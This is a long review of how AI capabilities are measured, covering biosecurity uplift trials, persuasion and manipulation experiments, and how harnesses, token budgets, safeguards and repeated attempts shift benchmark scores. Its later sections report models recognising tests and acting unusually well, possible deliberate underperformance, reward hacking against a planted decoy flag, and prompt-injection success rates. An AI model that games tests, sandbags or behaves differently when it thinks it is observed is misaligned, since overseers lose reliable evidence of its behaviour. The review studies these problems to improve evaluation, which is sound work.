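Zhang and colleagues summarise the uplift as "4.16 times more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the 4.16 figure in the same form. The laboratory trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so comparing it with 4.16 exaggerates the difference between the two studies, though the difference is large either way.

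A novice can succeed on a written test by copying a model's answers, but can't copy the finished product of laboratory work. Someone who submitted every answer a model gave would get the same score as the model, and in this study, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The uplift on a written test is therefore largely the model's own score, minus what people lose by asking poor questions or overruling good answers.

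Models made no clear difference on only one set, long-form virology, where novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that set. Part of the uplift on the other sets may therefore come from models helping novices find the right source, which a determined person could eventually do without a model.

Other trials ask people to write a plan, which experts then grade. RAND gave 15 teams internet access, and gave some of them a language model from the summer of 2023 as well. It found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' attack plans were. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically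 significant.

Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 such biologists, in which average scores were 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without. The difference was significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Anthropic's novice trials of earlier models contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that previous uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

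Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a pre-release model on planning tasks for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and is one of the few studies to cover all four. Participants had basic scientific education but no completed degree in the field. One group planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. This design separates the model's value for creating a plan from its value for improving one. The experts who graded the plans didn't know which group had written them.

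In every field, some plans written with the model earned expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Both results can be true, because people may be able to write equally good plans with the internet alone. Amazon tested its own model, so it had an interest in the outcome, but it set out criteria that another evaluator could apply.

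### Results that arrive after the next model

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Active Site published it in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 while participants were still working. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says that four new frontier models came out during the trial and that four people spent more than a year on the project. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

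Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The METR post argues that people who can run such a trial are scarce, and proposes running one about every six months and using benchmarks for models released in between. If a trial then found high uplift, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model it still controlled. The post acknowledges that this doesn't work for irreversible releases, including open-weight models such as Beam.

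As of November 2026, no completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. The trials of Mythos Preview and Amazon's model tested written work instead. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the result of repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models, and the median prediction was that 7% of the model group would finish. The forecasters made their predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published evidence about the older models' mistakes. A trial of the original size would be unlikely to distinguish 7% from the 5.2% who finished in 2025, so a repeat should either recruit many more people or set tasks that more of them can finish.

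### Early warnings and direct evidence

Written tests can serve as early warnings because developers can run them on every model before release. A low score used to help rule out danger, since a model that knows less than experts is unlikely to replace them. The METR post argues that benchmarks alone are no longer sufficient because models now beat experts on most of them. A model can also score high and still provide little uplift. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and a few months later it was among the models that made no significant difference to novices.

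Hong and colleagues conclude that safety assessments need validation in the physical world. A trial provides the only direct evidence of what people can do with a model, but it is limited to particular models, people and tasks. It can also understate the danger if participants haven't learned to use the models well. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped a model to diagnose a failed experiment.

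Novice trials and written tests are most useful together. The 2025 trial shows roughly how much uplift came with one level of written performance. A second trial, with models that score much higher on VCT, would begin to show whether uplift rises with the score. Without that second trial, a developer can't tell whether a gain from 45% to 60% on VCT would mean that many more novices become capable or almost none do.

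SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial gives this some support, as nine beginners completed the core sequence in eight weeks, five of them without a language model. However, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and the virus in the trial is generally easier to make than influenza.

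Trials with novices are also weak evidence about how much models help experts. A trained biologist can ask precise questions, reject bad answers and act on good ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that models will help people in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists will gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, experts' accuracy improved more than students' did, though neither improvement was statistically significant. None of the trials described here tested experienced biologists in a laboratory.

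A trial with specialists would need a different measure of success. If 90% of specialists can complete a standard task without a model, a model can raise the completion rate by at most 10 percentage points, however useful it is. The evaluator could instead measure time saved, or set a problem that specialists usually fail. According to the METR post, success is harder to define for new research than for established methods, expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and the more dangerous subject matter requires stricter oversight.

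## Persuasion experiments with human participants

People in the biology trials used a model to complete a task, but in a persuasion test the model tries to change what a person believes or does, so the result depends on the person as well as the model. Most of the evidence comes from online experiments in which paid participants give an opinion, read or discuss an argument, and then give their opinion again. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and AISI, led four of the largest experiments.

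### What each kind of test misses

The cheapest way to measure persuasion is to have one model judge another's text. A judge can label the persuasive techniques in thousands of messages, but its labels don't show whether the text changes anyone's mind. Simulating the audience doesn't solve this problem. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

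Researchers can instead show people a single message and compare their opinions with those of a control group. This measures real attitude change, but the model can't respond to objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

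Measuring people's opinions after a conversation doesn't show whether they will act on them. Some experiments therefore offer participants a real petition to sign or real money to give away. These tests come closest to the outcomes that matter, but the stakes are small, partly because researchers can't ethically induce serious harm.

### Single messages and model size

In 2024, the best evidence suggested that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages from 24 models, covering ten US political issues, on 25,982 American adults. The researchers gave the open-weight models the same instruction training so that the models differed mainly in size.

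A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the model). On this curve, doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 2.9. Going from 70 billion parameters to 700 billion gains only as much as going from 7 billion to 70 billion, but costs far more. The two leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

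Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why larger models did better. They scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. The leading models already had perfect scores, so making models larger seemed to offer little further gain.

The predicted ceiling applied only to single messages from models that nobody had trained to persuade. Both restrictions turned out to be important.

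### Why some conversations persuade more than others

The 2025 study, published in *Science*, tested conversations instead, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after discussing it with a model instructed to argue for one side. Control groups had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the model, its persuasion strategy and whether it had personal information about the participant, so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

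The main effects are below. Post-training is the training that turns a model that has learned from general text into a usable assistant.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times the training compute, models with identical post-training | 1.8 |
| Ten times the training compute, models post-trained by their developers | 0.3 (not significant) |
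| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, developers' models | 0.6 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, yet they differ in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points that the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. A developer can apparently make a model much more persuasive, intentionally or not, by changing its post-training. A persuasion test of one version may therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive the next will be, even if both have the same name.

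Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Fine-tuning models to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference. Because a small model can gain this much, the computing power used to train a system is a poor guide to how persuasive it is.

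The small effect of personal information is surprising, since many warnings about AI persuasion concern messages tailored to each voter. Strategies from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims.

A model with web search checked 466,769 of these claims and rated 81% of them accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when its prompt told it to use facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims on average and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, which is between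 six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

This doesn't mean that the falsehoods persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong.

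### Debaters and canvassers

If the volume of information persuades people, a model should have an advantage over even a very skilled person, whose typing speed is limited. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from AISI and Oxford that first appeared in June 2026. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three covered ten British policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a model, and a control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

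The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
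|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after, with both figures based on comparison with AI in the same experiment. The debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

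No individual persuader clearly beat the AI average, but the first experiment had fewer than 20 conversations per debater, too few to measure any one person's skill precisely.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human speed and length. Normally it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

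The AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much it can say, not from better wording, so the rules of the chat matter. Participants couldn't copy and paste, which kept AI-generated text out of the human messages, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers would face neither restriction and might do better than the debaters did, but would probably need something close to automation to match the AI's volume.

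The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, but the ratio is much less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to work in text, so the experiment didn't test who would raise more on a doorstep.

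### Changing minds and getting people to act

The models that are best at changing people's opinions are not necessarily the best at getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, using their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the AI versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

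These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With 15 conditions, an observed correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The comparison of strategies is more convincing. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but of the eight strategies tested, it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine several techniques increased them by 23.7 points.

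Attitudes changed mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. A political campaign could therefore use AI to mobilise its supporters without changing many minds, and a test that measured only attitudes would miss this. This difference also means that the number of claims the AI makes, which accounts for much of its lead over debaters, may not explain its lead over canvassers in raising donations.

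### Paid attention and fading effects

All these experiments used paid participants. Those in the 2025 study had to stay for only two turns of conversation but averaged seven, which suggests that many found the discussion interesting. However, they had chosen to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sustain long, demanding political discussions with AI outside such a study.

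The number of people who agree to talk can matter more than how persuasive the conversation is. If 2% of the people a campaign contacts have a full conversation with an AI that moves their opinion by 12.9 points, the average shift across everyone contacted is about 0.26 points. Human debaters, with an effect of 8.3 points, would produce the same average shift if 3.1% took part. The AI's main practical advantage may be that it can talk to everyone who is willing, while a campaign using human debaters has to find and pay enough of them.

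People could also encounter AI persuasion through ordinary chatbot use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so an actor who controlled a popular chatbot would already have an audience. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a position, so the experiments measured capability rather than propensity and don't show how persuasive such a chatbot would be in normal use.

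The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their debater and canvasser experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who reported their attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment showed no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

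An effect of 1.9 points months after one conversation could matter in a close election if enough people had the conversation. The effect's persistence also makes it less likely that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, since people who use chatbots tend to return to them.

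### Persuasion is not the same as manipulation

Attitude change can't measure manipulation, because people change their minds in response to good evidence as well as lies. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They distinguish how often a model attempts this from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

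The nine experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health. Some participants talked to a model that was explicitly told to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards with one-sided information, so the results show the model's effect relative to ordinary one-sided material, not its total effect.

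In the policy experiments, an automated judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. This difference had no significant effect on participants' beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, but the researchers didn't randomly assign individual techniques, so this may reflect the kinds of conversations in which the model used them. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment with people, and a change in opinion doesn't show that manipulation took place.

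The model was most effective on investment choices and least effective on health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US. A low persuasion score on British political issues would therefore be weak evidence that a model would be unpersuasive in financial scams in another country.

Asking participants whether they were misled doesn't solve the problem either. In the debater study, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

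### Whether developers should track persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, but stopped tracking it in the April 2025 version. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also created a list of research categories for risks that might be severe but didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this list also omitted persuasion. A RAND Europe researcher told Fortune (2025) that AI's persuasive abilities in politics were "still a contested issue".

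Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) made the opposite choice and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the level exploratory.

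EU rules have since led OpenAI to return to the subject. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the EU's Code of Practice, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets risk tiers for the other three but none for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing models beforehand.

There is a good case for this position, because the harm from a persuasive model depends on who uses it, for what purpose and how many people it reaches, and a test before release can't measure these. Nobody has established how many points of attitude change would be dangerous. People can also use the same ability to raise money for a charity or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, and monitoring gives a developer at least some evidence of how the model is being used.

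But monitoring detects misuse only after it has begun, and only on systems the developer can observe, which excludes open-weight models running on someone else's computer. The Model Spec's weakness is that it describes how a model should behave, not how persuasive the model would be if someone got around the rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, it acknowledged that current models did not yet fully reflect it.

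The capability is also less contested than it was in April 2025. Leading models persuade better than experts in text conversations with paid strangers, but no comparable result exists for severe harm. This is a reason to measure persuasion before release without yet setting a fixed threshold for the score. A developer could run the same experiment on each new model and its predecessor, and monitor the new model more closely if the score jumped as it did between the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI may reconsider its approach anyway. In August 2026 it said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

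## Experiments that vary the test conditions

In the debating experiments, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited its responses to human speed and length. Scores on tests without human participants also depend on the harness, prompt, token budget, number of attempts and safeguards used with the model. Researchers can measure the effect of each by changing it while keeping the model the same.

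### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the goal and rules by acting, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. The benchmark allows an unusually clean comparison of harnesses, although it doesn't test a dangerous ability. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model with different harnesses, both published on the same day in September 2026.

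With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions, and when the history gets long, it replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, so the fairest comparison is within each row of this table.

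| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but by only about three points with the adapter. A study that used only one harness could therefore have found that reasoning effort had a large effect or almost none.

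The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same minimal interface. The adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a dangerous ability, the adapter result usually matters more, because OpenAI's customers can switch these features on. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

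OpenAI had already tried the same change on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize measured an even larger gap in its own runs with a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

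Better harnesses don't always raise scores. METR tried Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant difference from its own harness, according to a correction in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. The choice of harness probably matters most when a simple one lacks something the task requires, such as memory.

Tools can also change what a test measures. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and the model built software for individual games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

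### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of solving a given task at least once in ten attempts. The gain is smaller if the 30% is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. A model that succeeds on 60% of attempts at half the tasks, and never on the others, also averages 30%, but ten attempts would raise its score only to about 50%.

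Published scores sometimes count several attempts. Astra scored 99.2% on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how compiled programs function, but software developer Simon Willison notes that this score counts success within four attempts. The model's success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 70%, since four independent attempts at that rate would also give 99.2% (1 − 0.3^4).

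The formula also applies to attacks on a model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 such attempts succeeds against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the rates per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%. A test with only one attempt would therefore make both models look nearly immune.

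Attackers can try repeatedly when failures waste little and nobody notices them. For example, someone searching for flaws in a downloaded program can run a model on it thousands of times. They get far fewer tries when a failure sets off an alarm, identifies them or uses up scarce material.

The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting models submit up to 999 answers to each problem, with and without telling them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-bench Pro the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On three other benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to eventual success.

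Even in the condition without feedback, the scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. A score based on the best of 20 answers overstates how much the model helps a user who can't tell which one is correct.

### Token budgets

A model can also fail because it runs out of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments that AISI ran with Irregular, a security testing company. Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

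Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much additional budget as the last. But a model with a low success rate can still be cheap to exploit if the attacker can keep trying. At $10 a run, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs an average of $200 per success.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that when a task takes a person twice as long, an agent needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. No model that AISI tested finished its cyber range "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens.

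Increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the best 80% time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks from about two hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May 2026. The larger budget also made the measured trend over the past year about 60% steeper. For example, if the horizon doubled every five months with the small budget, it would double about every three months with the large one.

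McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gained beyond the largest budget that published evaluations usually allow. The gains are averages across six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
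| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 problems, so each problem is worth about eight points. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro, the two software benchmarks, are small because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI measured an improvement of about 25% on them between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

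Plotting the score against the token budget shows whether a model has reached a plateau, but a plateau can have more than one cause. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off before the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could not get any further, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. Three other models were still improving at the limit, so their scores are only lower bounds.

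### Safeguards and hidden abilities

Safeguards can replace a model's answer with a refusal or with another model's answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this complicated independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters stopped flagged prompts from reaching the model. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, and evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had replied. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and evaluators could either count it as a failure or retry the prompt with Opus 4.8.

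Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15. Its score is 60% if refusals count as failures, 71% if the evaluator drops them, and 75% if they count as successes. The 60% figure describes the product with its safeguards, and the 75% figure is an upper limit on the model's ability. For an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards, the upper limit is the safer basis for a decision.

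Another check is to train the model on the task, which may reveal an ability that prompting has missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) took small models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password and tried to recover the hidden ability without it by training them. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one type of problem also improved performance on others.

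The models in the experiment are now outdated, but the method is still useful because the researchers knew what each model could do. If training on good examples barely raises a model's score, the low score is more likely due to lack of ability than to poor prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may fail when nobody can supply good examples, which could happen if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of human experts. It also doesn't measure gains from tools or from much larger training runs. Developers' own post-training can matter too, as it apparently did for GPT-4o's persuasiveness.

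### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving 12 models records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

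These measurements have their own biases. Every model used as a judge found records of real use more natural when Claude models had written them, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in the judgments.

Being able to recognise a test is different from tending to think about tests unprompted. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs on some tests. Li and colleagues report this result and also cite work in which OpenAI's o3, after training for capabilities alone, began to reason about how it would be graded. Apollo later found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, and OpenAI reports even more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra.

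The percentages can't be compared directly because the tests differ. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that measures of evaluation awareness from six kinds of experiment on open models were barely correlated. Counting only the cases where a model writes that it is being tested gives a minimum for awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Awareness of being tested is most damaging to propensity tests, which are meant to measure how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised Anthropic's alignment tests and then behaved unusually well. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of this recognition. The model then mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well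 as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles, but even this harmless explanation would make the results a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

Some evaluators have withheld conclusions because a model recognised their tests. Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail and murder, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment. However, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. A model may also behave worse in a simulation than in real use if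 it infers that its simulated actions have no consequences.

Capability tests are less vulnerable to a model's awareness that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a hacking exercise, for example, still has to find the flaw. But the model could use that awareness to lower its score by deliberately underperforming, or to raise it by cheating.

External biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it is to explain a low score. Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio found both improvements and declines, and two experts judged the model weak overall at coming up with threats. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz attributes this pattern to evaluation awareness. That is possible, but the testers ran separate evaluations, so differences between the tasks could also explain why their results differed.

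### Cheating and leaked answers

METR published three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because of reward hacking. OpenAI has since built a test that measures reward hacking directly. The test uses some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, with a second flag planted as a decoy in the surrounding test software, which the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

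OpenAI cautions that Astra's result of zero is limited evidence because the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises. It also says that its alignment results should be read alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, so it remains possible that Astra recognised the trap.

OpenAI says that reaching the second flag takes about as much effort as some of the easier ExploitGym problems, so a successful attack on the decoy still shows some hacking skill. Evaluators should therefore report these attacks separately from honest solutions.

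Training on test material, known as contamination, also inflates scores. ARC Prize guards against this by basing its official scores on a semi-private set of games rather than the public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games, but this gap doesn't prove contamination, because the semi-private games may be harder. If several models' scores all fell by about as much, the semi-private games are probably harder, while a much larger drop for one model would suggest that it was trained on the public games.

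Another check is to test a model on tasks that appeared after its training data cutoff. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's cutoff. With both private and new tasks, a model may still have practised heavily on similar ones, which could raise its score without improving the broader ability the evaluator cares about.

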